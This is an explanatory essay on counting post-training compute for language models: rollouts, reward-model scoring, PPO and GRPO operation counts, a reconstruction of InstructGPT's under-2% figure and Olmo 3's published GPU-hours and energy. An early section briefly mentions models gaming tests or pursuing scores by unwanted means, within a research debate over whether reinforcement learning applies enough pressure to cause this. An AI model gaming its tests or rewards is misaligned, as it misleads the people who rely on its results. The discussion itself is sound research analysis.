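# Counting rollouts, reward-model inference and gradient updates in post-training compute totals

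## One step of reinforcement learning and what each part costs

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Post-training turns that model into an assistant or an agent, and usually includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some process scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers usually measure the compute used in both stages in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications. The post-training share is post-training compute divided by total training compute.

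That share used to be small. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the process as a way of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training had "a limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun had similarly compared predictive learning to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats the comparison but adds that, for agents, reinforcement learning may now account for a larger share of compute than the cherry implies.

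The inference that low compute means weak training pressure matters most in arguments about safety. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so people naturally suspect it when a model games a test or pursues a score by unwanted means. In the discussion under Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), a commenter argued that only a great deal of selection could pull models away from the mostly benign habits they pick up from human text. The commenter thought developers would probably never apply that much, because reinforcement learning "only selects a little" for such things. Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, replied that developers will be applying a lot of optimisation power. Compute is a tempting measure in such disputes because it is one of the few quantities outsiders can estimate.

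Compute may be a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning influences a model. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that reinforcement learning could use half of all training compute and still supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. One reader objected that a model's goals and reasoning habits may take up very little information and still matter more for alignment than all the facts it has stored, and Byrnes largely agreed.

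The argument depends on selection pressure, which is how strongly differences in score change the answers the model gives afterwards. In a made-up example from Byrnes, a model accomplishes a task 0.1% of the time after pretraining and 90% of the time after reinforcement learning. The pressure on that task was strong, even if few processors were used to produce it. A run that scores a billion answers but leaves the model answering as before has applied almost no pressure.

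People disagree about what belongs in a compute total. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, asks whether the total for a small model trained on data written by a large one should include the compute behind the large model. A similar question arises at every step of reinforcement learning. Most of what happens in a step is ordinary text generation and scoring, so a total that counts only the weight updates will differ from one that counts everything.

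### From a prompt to a weight update

The policy is the model being trained, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 86 works, describes training as a loop in which the policy generates answers, a reward signal evaluates them, and the trainer updates the policy, which then generates the next batch. Because each update changes the policy, the answers have to be newly generated. Pretraining doesn't use compute to generate its text, which already exists.

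Suppose a step begins with 250 mathematics problems, and the policy generates eight answers to each. One complete answer, with all its intermediate reasoning, is a rollout, and the eight rollouts for the same problem form a group. For an agent, a rollout can also contain tool calls and their results. The step produces 2,000 rollouts, or 8 million tokens at an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout.

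Scoring assigns each rollout a reward. For a math problem, a short program can compare the final result with the known answer, which takes almost no compute. When no program can check the answer, developers either use a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people or other judges prefer) or ask another language model to judge it.

The trainer then converts rewards into advantages. An advantage states how much better or worse a rollout did than a baseline, and in the simplest scheme the baseline is the average of the group:

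advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group with two right answers out of eight has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. It uses all the compute allotted for generation but contributes nothing to the update.

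In the update, the trainer runs the policy over the rollouts again, computes how to change each weight so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and those with negative advantage less probable, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. The new weights then go to the processors that generate text, and the next step starts.

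An operation count captures little of what determines the selection pressure in this procedure. That pressure depends on the spread of scores within a group, the size of the weight change and the number of steps. A degenerate group that the trainer leaves in the batch requires as much arithmetic as an informative one of the same length.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for most of the published work, and they need different numbers of models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, can involve four:

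- the policy itself;
- a reward model, which scores the finished rollout;
- a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, which serves to penalise the policy for drifting too far from where it began;
- a value model, or critic, which predicts from a half-written answer how much reward is still to come.

The value model supplies the baseline. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. At each token t, the trainer computes a surprise term, δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r is the reward received, V is the value model's prediction, and γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after a token, that token was better than expected. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from there to the end of the answer, so credit can differ between tokens in the same rollout. The value model is a second large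 network that needs training alongside the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced it with the group's average reward as the baseline and the same advantage for every token of a rollout. Removing the critic saves considerable compute because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But the quality of the baseline now depends on the group. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate depends on the group's size, the diversity of its rewards, and even the convention for computing the standard deviation. Developers therefore tend to sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, so the additional rollouts use some of the compute saved on the critic.

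Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the original GRPO work used a reward model, and that a reward model is unnecessary when the task has checkable answers. Wolfe calls the idea that GRPO itself removes the reward model a common misconception. The reference model is also optional. Standard GRPO penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, but Zhang and colleagues, for example, left that penalty out of their runs.

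Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy. For every token, the trainer computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. A favoured token stops contributing to the weight change once its ratio rises above a ceiling, commonly 1.2, and a disfavoured token stops contributing once its ratio falls below a floor, commonly 0.8. The trainer still does the computation for these tokens. The limit can take effect only when the trainer keeps learning from rollouts after the weights have changed, because until then the two policies are identical and every ratio is exactly 1.

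### The 2N and 6N rules

The standard way to count operations goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It applies to dense models, which use every weight to process every token. In a forward pass, which computes the model's output, the model multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running sum. With two operations per weight, a model with N weights, also called parameters, performs about 2N operations per token.

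A gradient update also needs a backward pass. For each weight, the trainer computes how the error depends on the weight and how it depends on the input the weight multiplies. The second result lets it carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each computation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass, bringing the total for training on a token to 6N. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the weights, N should be the number of active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* advises.

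Both rules leave out the operations of the attention mechanism, by which a token draws on earlier ones, that grow with the length of the text. In a transformer of ordinary proportions, these increase the total by a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. With a width of 5,000, a context of 4,000 tokens adds about 7%, and one of 32,000 tokens adds more than half. Generating long reasoning rollouts can therefore take noticeably more than 2N operations per token. The backward pass grows along with the forward pass, though, so the ratio between sampling and updating changes much less than the total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for the vocabulary, which matters mainly in small models.

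For a policy with 10 billion parameters and the 8 million rollout tokens from above, sampling takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 8 × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and one update pass takes three times as many. With GRPO, a rule check and no reference model, the compute total includes only these two terms. PPO with four models of equal size adds a forward pass over every rollout for each of the reward, reference and value models, as well as an update to the value model.

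| Part of the step | GRPO with rule check | PPO with four equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the rollouts | 2N (25%) | 2N (10%) |
| Reward model, forward pass | none | 2N (10%) |
| Reference model, forward pass | none | 2N (10%) |
| Value model, forward pass | none | 2N (10%) |
| Policy update | 6N (75%) | 6N (30%) |
| Value model update | none | 6N (30%) |
| Total per token | 8N | 20N |
| Total for the step | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

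In the GRPO case, sampling takes a quarter of the operations. In the PPO case, sampling and scoring together take 40%, and sampling alone takes 10%. At least when measured in operations, then, generating and scoring answers takes less than half the compute in both cases, contrary to the common claim that it takes most of it. The claim becomes true for PPO if the value model's training is counted as scoring rather than as an update, which raises the share to 70%.

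An intermediate recipe, GRPO with a reference model of equal size, uses 10N per token, 40% of it outside the update. Adding an equal-sized reward model raises the total to 12N, half of it outside the update. Dropping the value model from PPO saves 8N per token, which is the total GRPO uses per token in the left-hand column, so the saving is enough to double the number of rollouts there.

### When only some of the tokens reach the update

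The trainer often doesn't use every token the policy generates, although the table assumes it does. Wolfe describes dynamic sampling, which drops prompts that the policy already answers perfectly and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It drops more prompts as the policy improves. Other methods generate many rollouts and train only on the most informative ones. Zhang and colleagues' scheduler has a mode that stops unfinished rollouts once it has enough complete ones and discards the partial text.

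Let f be the fraction of sampled tokens that reach the update. The policy generates 1/f tokens for each token the trainer uses, so sampling takes 2N/f operations per trained token, while the update still takes 6N. Sampling therefore takes more compute than the update when f is below one third. In the running example, if three quarters of the 8 million tokens are discarded before the update, sampling still takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations but the update takes only 1.2 × 10¹⁷, so sampling's share of the total rises from 25% to 57%.

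Reusing rollouts has the opposite effect and lowers the sampling share of operations. PPO in particular often makes several passes over the same rollouts. With K passes, the update takes 6NK operations per distinct token, the break-even fraction falls to 1/(3K), and the sampling share becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 3fK).

| Fraction of tokens used | One pass | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 14% | 8% |
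| One half | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| One third | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| One tenth | 77% | 63% | 45% |

K is the number of times each token goes through the trainer. A trainer that splits a batch into four parts and updates the weights after each part makes four updates, but each token goes through only once, so the compute is the same as for one update on the whole batch. Developers cannot raise K at will, because after the first update the rollouts come from an older version of the policy, and Zhang and colleagues warn that training on increasingly stale data can make the process unstable. The ceiling on probability ratios also starts to limit updates, so later passes tend to produce less change per operation.

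Scoring models raise the break-even point again, provided they process every rollout before the trainer discards any. With one reward model as large as the policy, each sampled token takes 4N operations before the update, so sampling and scoring together take more operations than a single update pass when f is below two thirds. A recipe that filters heavily and scores with a large model can therefore spend most of its operations outside the update. This can't happen in a recipe that scores with a rule check and trains once on every rollout.

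### Why generation takes most of the time

Rollouts' share of the time differs from their share of the compute, even when the trainer uses every token. Gholipour and colleagues measured rollouts at 49% of the average step's time on one workload and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. Other studies they cite report about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%.

During an update, all the tokens of a rollout already exist, so a processor can load a layer's weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. It can do the same when a scoring model evaluates a finished answer. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the processor must read the model's weights from memory again for every new token.

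Nvidia's H100 processor can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and read roughly 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. The 10-billion-parameter policy occupies 20 billion bytes at two bytes per weight, so reading it takes about 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.02 milliseconds. A processor generating one answer at a time therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, and its utilisation, the fraction of peak arithmetic speed that the job achieves, is around 0.3%.

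Generating many answers in parallel is much more efficient, because the processor can read the weights once to generate a token for every answer. With about 300 answers, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. In practice the gain stops before that, because at every token the processor must also read each answer's key-value cache, the stored record of its previous tokens. This cache grows with the answer, and other answers can't share the part specific to it.

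Uneven rollout lengths lower utilisation further. Zhang and colleagues examined a batch of 512 rollouts in which 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% reached the length limit. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, many processors sit idle or run at very low utilisation on the few unfinished rollouts. Zhang and colleagues put the idle share in their baseline at 74%, and their scheduler, which groups rollouts by length, brought it below 6%. The reserved hardware then finishes sooner, though a rollout of a given length still takes the same amount of arithmetic.

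### Operations, GPU-hours and energy

A GPU-hour is one processor reserved for one hour, however much arithmetic it does in that time. GPU time is the number of operations divided by the product of peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large distributed training runs. If utilisation in the GRPO example is 40% for the update and, purely for illustration, 5% for generation, the update takes 1,200 processor-seconds and sampling takes 3,200. Sampling then accounts for a quarter of the operations but almost three quarters of the GPU time. With one pass over every token, sampling and the update take equal GPU time when generation runs at a third of the trainer's utilisation, here about 13%.

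Energy gives yet another figure. It is power multiplied by time, and a processor that is waiting for memory generally draws less power than one doing arithmetic at full stretch. If it draws 700 watts during the update and 420 while generating (again an assumption), the same step looks like this:

| Unit | Sampling | Update | Sampling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 25% |
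| GPU-hours | 0.89 | 0.33 | 73% |
| Energy, processors only | 0.37 kWh | 0.23 kWh | 62% |

Energy estimates based on hardware specifications can hide the difference between how energy and GPU-hours are split across phases. Epoch AI's formula for power multiplies the number of processors by their rated power and then by factors for the servers and the building. That is reasonable for sizing a data centre, but applying it to the phases of a reinforcement-learning run would just reproduce the GPU-hour split, because a GPU's rated power is the same in every phase.

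Wall-clock time and GPU-hours can give different splits between generation and training. The splits match when the same processors take turns at both tasks. But many systems divide the hardware into a generator and a trainer that run at the same time. If the generator has 300 processors and the trainer has 100, generation accounts for 75% of the GPU-hours, even though both run for the whole period.

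Gholipour and colleagues warn that time, accelerator-hours, tokens and money are "not interchangeable" as measures of resource use, and some techniques move two measures in opposite directions. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them all in one parallel pass. Because the policy rejects some of the proposals, each token it keeps takes more operations than in ordinary decoding, but the answer arrives sooner. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens can account for 70% of training time, and in another that they can consume 70% of "computational resources". If the second phrase meant a share of operations, it would imply that most of the tokens never reached the update, or that something else was using a great many operations.

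Converting carelessly between processor-seconds and operations can produce errors larger than many of the disputed shares. The example step uses 4,400 processor-seconds. Multiplying this by peak speed and the 40% utilisation of ordinary training gives 1.76 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 2.75 times the true count of 6.4 × 10¹⁷.

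## InstructGPT: what the 2022 figure of under 2% contained

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervised fine-tuning of its largest (175-billion-parameter) models took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. These numbers are consistent with OpenAI's figure of less than 2% for InstructGPT.

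A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) calculated GPT-3's pretraining compute with the 6N rule. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. They ignored attention, which they expected to add less than 10%.

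Supervised fine-tuning took 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and reinforcement learning took 1.65%, for a total of 1.8%. Post-training's share of total training compute is 1.75%, so the choice of denominator hardly matters here.

The two post-training figures are for different models. The figure of 4.9 petaflop/s-days is for a comparison model trained for 16 passes over the example answers. The reinforcement-learning run started from a separate model, trained for two passes over them with 10% pretraining text added. That training would have taken about 0.7 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI offered customers other models, trained with what it called a "similar but slightly different training method".

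### Reconstructing the 60 petaflop/s-days

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper gives most of the numbers needed to reconstruct the larger figure. Reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one rollout. Prompts and answers could each be up to 1,000 tokens long. The trainer processed the episodes in batches of 512, split each batch into eight parts, and used each episode only once. That makes 500 batches and 4,000 weight updates. There were about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times.

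At 2,000 tokens per episode, the run had 512 million tokens. By the 6N rule, updating the policy on them would take 6.2 petaflop/s-days, about a tenth of the reported figure.

Most of the remainder comes from ordinary next-word training. In early runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, they mixed in text from GPT-3's pretraining data, at eight examples per episode. For each part of a batch, the trainer computed one gradient from the rewards and another from the pretraining text, then added the two before changing the weights. The combined objective was:

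average of [reward − β × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability)] + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The first term is the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The second keeps the policy good at predicting the text it was first trained on. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. On a smaller model, they tried raising β to 100 times its normal value instead of using the second term, but this did not restore the test scores and sharply reduced the reward.

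Eight pretraining examples of 2,048 tokens for each of 256,000 episodes make 4.2 billion tokens, which require 51 petaflop/s-days at 6N FLOP per token. The reward-driven updates add 6.2 petaflop/s-days, for a total of 57, close to the reported 60. Nearly nine tenths of the gradient computation in this reinforcement learning run was therefore next-word prediction, meant to limit drift from the base model. The reward-driven updates used only 0.17% as much compute as pretraining.

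The method can be checked against the supervised model, which trained on 12,725 examples 16 times. Counting each example as 2,000 tokens gives the reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days. But the prompts in that dataset averaged only 408 tokens, and the example answers were usually much shorter still, so OpenAI apparently counted every example as 2,000 tokens regardless of its length. The same convention probably overstates the reward-driven part too. Prompts in the reinforcement-learning dataset averaged 166 tokens, so even if every answer had reached the 1,000-token limit, updating on the actual text would have taken 3.6 petaflop/s-days, or 0.1% of pretraining compute.

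This breakdown is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own, and better records could prove it wrong. It assumes that each mixed-in pretraining example was 2,048 tokens long, because Brown and colleagues always filled the full context of that length when pretraining GPT-3. Much shorter examples, or a ratio other than eight in the largest run, would change the result. But the rest of the recipe is far too small to account for 60 petaflop/s-days without roughly the assumed amount of pretraining text. The compute log of the 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues trained without the mix would provide a more direct test. The reconstruction implies about 6 petaflop/s-days for that model's policy updates, so a logged figure near 50 would refute it.

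Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated InstructGPT's post-training at 0.31% of pretraining compute, with 0.14% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.17% for reinforcement learning. Their estimate is about a sixth of OpenAI's total because they counted the same 256,000 episodes but left out the pretraining text mixed into training.

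### What sampling and scoring add

The figures so far exclude the compute used to generate the answers. At 2N operations per token, running the policy over all 512 million prompt and answer tokens takes 2.1 petaflop/s-days. Computing the penalty requires another forward pass through the reference model, which is the same size. The reward model and the value model have only 6 billion parameters each, a size Ouyang and colleagues chose partly to save compute.

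| Part of the run | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates on pretraining text | 51.0 | 1.40% |
| Policy updates on rollouts | 6.2 | 0.17% |
| Sampling the rollouts | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Reference model, forward pass | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Reward model, forward pass | 0.07 | 0.002% |
| Value model, forward pass and update | 0.3 | 0.01% |
| Total | 61.7 | 1.69% |

Including everything raises the total only slightly, from 57.2 to 61.7 petaflop/s-days. The reported 60 falls between these figures, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI counted sampling and scoring. The additions raise the reward-driven part proportionally more, from 6.2 to 10.7 petaflop/s-days, the latter being 0.29% of pretraining compute.

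Training the reward model also took little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.03 petaflop/s-days, assuming one sequence for each of 33,000 prompts. But contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so the true figure could be up to nine times as high, or about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day.

The total is much larger if it includes the reward model's pretraining. The reward model started from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. The closest model that Brown and colleagues list has 6.7 billion and took 139 petaflop/s-days to train, more than twice the compute of the entire reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI had already trained the smaller GPT-3 models for other purposes, which is a reason to leave this pretraining out, but a developer who trained a reward model from scratch would have to include it.

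Ouyang and colleagues report that adding the pretraining text doubled training time, whereas the operation counts above imply almost six times as much computation. The gap could mean that generation was very slow, but it could also mean that the trial used a smaller model. They don't give the model size for this trial, and they ran similar trials on a policy with 1.3 billion parameters. For a policy that small, the 6-billion-parameter reward and value models account for most of the computation in the reward-driven part, and by operation counts alone, adding the text would increase total computation by a factor of 1.9. The doubling is therefore weak evidence of how the largest run divided its processor time.

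### From a small share to weak pressure

OpenAI drew a conclusion only about new capabilities from the small share. People also infer more broadly that little post-training compute puts little pressure on behaviour, and, in reverse, that more compute puts more pressure on it. In the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, one commenter accepted that reinforcement learning conveys far less information per token, but thought that spending as much compute on it as on pretraining would still be "quite a lot". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, similarly expect that massively scaling up post-training will make models less like their base models.

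Compute did not measure how strongly each part of training shaped InstructGPT's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with and without pretraining text mixed in, and contractors who compared the answers showed no large change in preference. Removing the text removed most of the compute but left most of the improvement, which must therefore have come mainly from the supervised examples and the small reward-driven part of training.

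The mix did reduce the damage to other abilities. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 69.8 when its prompt included a few worked examples. The model trained without the mix scored 52.0, and the one trained with it scored 69.9. Some of the loss without the mix may have come from supervised fine-tuning, since the supervised comparison model scored 65.9, but the reward-driven updates seem to have caused most of it. Counteracting those updates took most of the run's compute.

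A developer can therefore raise the share by adding pretraining text, without scoring any more answers. Ouyang and colleagues also tried four and 32 pretraining examples per episode. With four, the model often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. At the scale of the largest model, counting only policy updates, these settings would put reinforcement learning at 0.9% and 5.8% of pretraining compute, even though the number of rollouts and the reward-driven computation would be the same in both.

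The comparison between model sizes is even harder to reconcile with weak pressure. Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining the small model took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, and by the same accounting as above, its post-training took about one more, including the reward model's training. For the people judging the answers, that post-training, together with the contractors' examples and rankings, outweighed a 130-fold difference in pretraining compute.

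Davidson and colleagues try to separate the contributions of the two post-training stages by estimating how much larger a model would have to be to make the same gains in these comparisons. They find that supervised fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase in scale, and that reinforcement learning was worth a further increase of more than 130-fold. These estimates depend heavily on the chosen measure. The reward model learned to predict contractors' preferences, so a preference test measures almost exactly what the model was trained for. Davidson and colleagues find no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

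The comparison might also have favoured InstructGPT because most of the test prompts came from customers using earlier versions of it, and these prompts suited a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also showed much the same preferences. However, adding examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt reduced how often contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, from 85% of the time to 71%.

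That partial recovery supports OpenAI's narrower claim. If GPT-3 can do better when shown what is wanted, it already had some of the ability, and training made it the default. *LIMA* (2023) also supports this claim. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning, and found that the model could learn specific answer formats from a handful of examples. A small amount of training can evidently change behaviour a great deal when the model already has the underlying skill. Rewards may therefore not explain everything that InstructGPT gained, since its supervised examples could have had a similar effect.

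The evidence is mixed on whether post-training can do more than bring out existing abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. InstructGPT's training did not test whether a model could learn a hard new skill by trial and error, because its rewards came from human preferences among fairly short answers.

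### What developers have disclosed since

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained models with "a tiny bit of other training on top", in a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He said the use of reinforcement learning to train long chains of reasoning began in 2024.

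As post-training grew, public information about it at the leading closed labs became less precise. The InstructGPT paper gave operation counts for each stage, along with the batch sizes, episode counts and data ratios needed to check them. Outsiders now often have to guess even post-training's overall share of compute. In one post, Byrnes at first recalled hearing that reinforcement learning took more than half of frontier training compute, but could not remember the source. A reader replied with an AI model's guess of about 20%, based on public models and hints about private ones. Byrnes changed the post to give that figure, while allowing that the true share might still exceed 50%.

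Marks and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's alignment blog that post-training "scaled up substantially" during 2025, but they gave no figure. They theorise that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model learned to simulate in pretraining, and they had not noticed the theory predicting behaviour less well over that year. This is some evidence against the idea that more post-training compute must transform a model, but it rests on their impressions, and outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was without knowing how much the compute grew.

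## Olmo 3: a complete public account of one training run

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released in late 2025. Its developers have published most of the numbers that closed labs withhold. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, code and settings, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours and energy of every training stage. With both papers, readers can calculate the post-training share under several counting rules and compare the results.

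The family has models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. Of the four, the 32B Think model used by far the most compute in post-training.

### Hours and energy by stage

After ordinary pretraining, the developers trained the 32B model on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text (midtraining) and then on long documents. They then used supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which Morrison and colleagues call thinking SFT. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

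| Stage of 32B Think | Tokens trained on | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 | 1,422,705 |
| Midtraining, two runs | 200 billion | 29,058 | 40,543 |
| Long documents | 100 billion | 23,497 | 26,559 |
| Thinking SFT, two runs | 90 billion | 18,070 | 24,864 |
| DPO | not listed | 661 | 499 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 12,148 |
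| Reinforcement learning, generator | none | 68,500 | 85,817 |
| Total | | 1,217,473 | 1,613,135 |

Morrison and colleagues call the first four rows the shared base because the Instruct model also starts from it. The shared base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The energy figures cover the whole data centre, with GPU power multiplied by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to include cooling and other overheads.

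The two accounts disagree about some of the token counts. Morrison and colleagues label the 32B pretraining run as 6 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues planned one pass over 5.93 trillion tokens, which the 7B model completed, but they stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion. The 6 trillion label therefore fits only the 7B model. For the long-document stage, Morrison and colleagues give 50 billion tokens and Ettinger and colleagues give 100 billion. The hours fit 100 billion better. At 50 billion, the stage would have taken the 32B model more than three times as long per token as midtraining, compared with about twice as long for the 7B model.

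For thinking SFT, Morrison and colleagues list about 22 billion tokens per run. The developers went through the data twice, which matches the 45.2 billion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues list. The developers did two such runs with different learning rates, for a total of about 90 billion tokens, and then averaged the weights.

### The generator and the trainer

The reinforcement-learning system used 160 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to update the weights simultaneously. Dividing each group's GPU-hours by its number of GPUs gives 428 hours, or 17.8 days, so the GPU-hours measure how long the developers reserved the processors. Generation accounts for 71% of the reinforcement-learning hours because it was assigned 160 of the 224 GPUs, and a different allocation would have changed that share.

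The trainer spent about 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. Ettinger and colleagues report that in one representative run, an average step took 1,000 seconds, 125 of them spent on training. By that measure the trainer was idle 87.5% of the time, unless weight transfers and similar tasks filled some of the gap. The developers couldn't give the trainer fewer GPUs, because they had already used the smallest configuration that would hold the model and its training state in memory. They suspect they could have arranged the setup better.

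If only a quarter of the trainer's hours for the 32B model count as active, the trainer used 6,850 GPU-hours, a tenth of the generator's total. Ettinger and colleagues say generation used about five times as much compute as training for this model, and 14 times as much for the 7B model. Their figure of 14 follows from seven machines generating and two training for a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the 32B model, with 20 machines generating and eight training, gives ten instead of about five.

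Idle GPUs use less power, so the energy split is more lopsided than the split in hours. The trainer's GPUs drew between 130 and 220 watts across the Olmo runs, compared with about 650 in pretraining the 32B model. Morrison and colleagues estimate about 600 watts for the generator, and their energy figure matches a calculation from that estimate: 68,500 hours × 0.6 kilowatts × 1.74 × 1.2 = 85,817 kWh. The same calculation matches the figures for the other three models' generators to within about a kilowatt-hour. The generator's 88% share of reinforcement-learning energy therefore depends on an assumed power level. At 400 watts, the share would fall to 82%.

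It is also unclear which run these figures describe. Ettinger and colleagues list 750 steps for 32B Think, each with eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts, or 768,000 rollouts. If those rollouts totaled 18.7 billion tokens, they would average about 24,000 tokens each, but the reported average is 14,628. The same calculation for the 7B model gives a believable 12,100. At 12,100 tokens per rollout, 18.7 billion tokens would fill about 1,500 steps, and 428 hours at 1,000 seconds per step also comes to about 1,500. Morrison and colleagues seem to have counted a run roughly twice as long as the one Ettinger and colleagues list.

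That longer run could be part of the extension that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. The original reinforcement learning took about five days, and the developers later continued it for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. If all 26 days used 224 GPUs, reinforcement learning would have taken about 140,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the GPU-hours used to produce the final model.

### From 0.3% to 17%

The published figures support several defensible post-training shares. The last column of the table counts thinking SFT as post-training, as Ettinger and colleagues do, instead of as part of the shared base.

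| What counts as post-training | Calculation | Share | With thinking SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in reinforcement-learning updates | 18.7 ÷ 5,909 billion tokens | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| The same plus generation, if no tokens were discarded | 150 ÷ 35,492 billion N | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Trainer hours, with generator hours left out of the total | 27,400 ÷ 1,148,973 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| All reinforcement-learning energy | 97,965 ÷ 1,613,135 kWh | 6.1% | 7.6% |
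| All reinforcement-learning hours | 95,900 ÷ 1,217,473 | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Hours for the whole Olmo 3 project, including development | 1,412,630 ÷ 8,335,040 | 17% | 21% |

The operation counts use the 2N and 6N rules and ignore attention. They also leave out DPO, but including it would have little effect on any row; adding it to the numerator raises the share of hours by 0.05 percentage points. Using 6 trillion pretraining tokens instead of 5.5 trillion lowers the first share from 0.32% to 0.29%.

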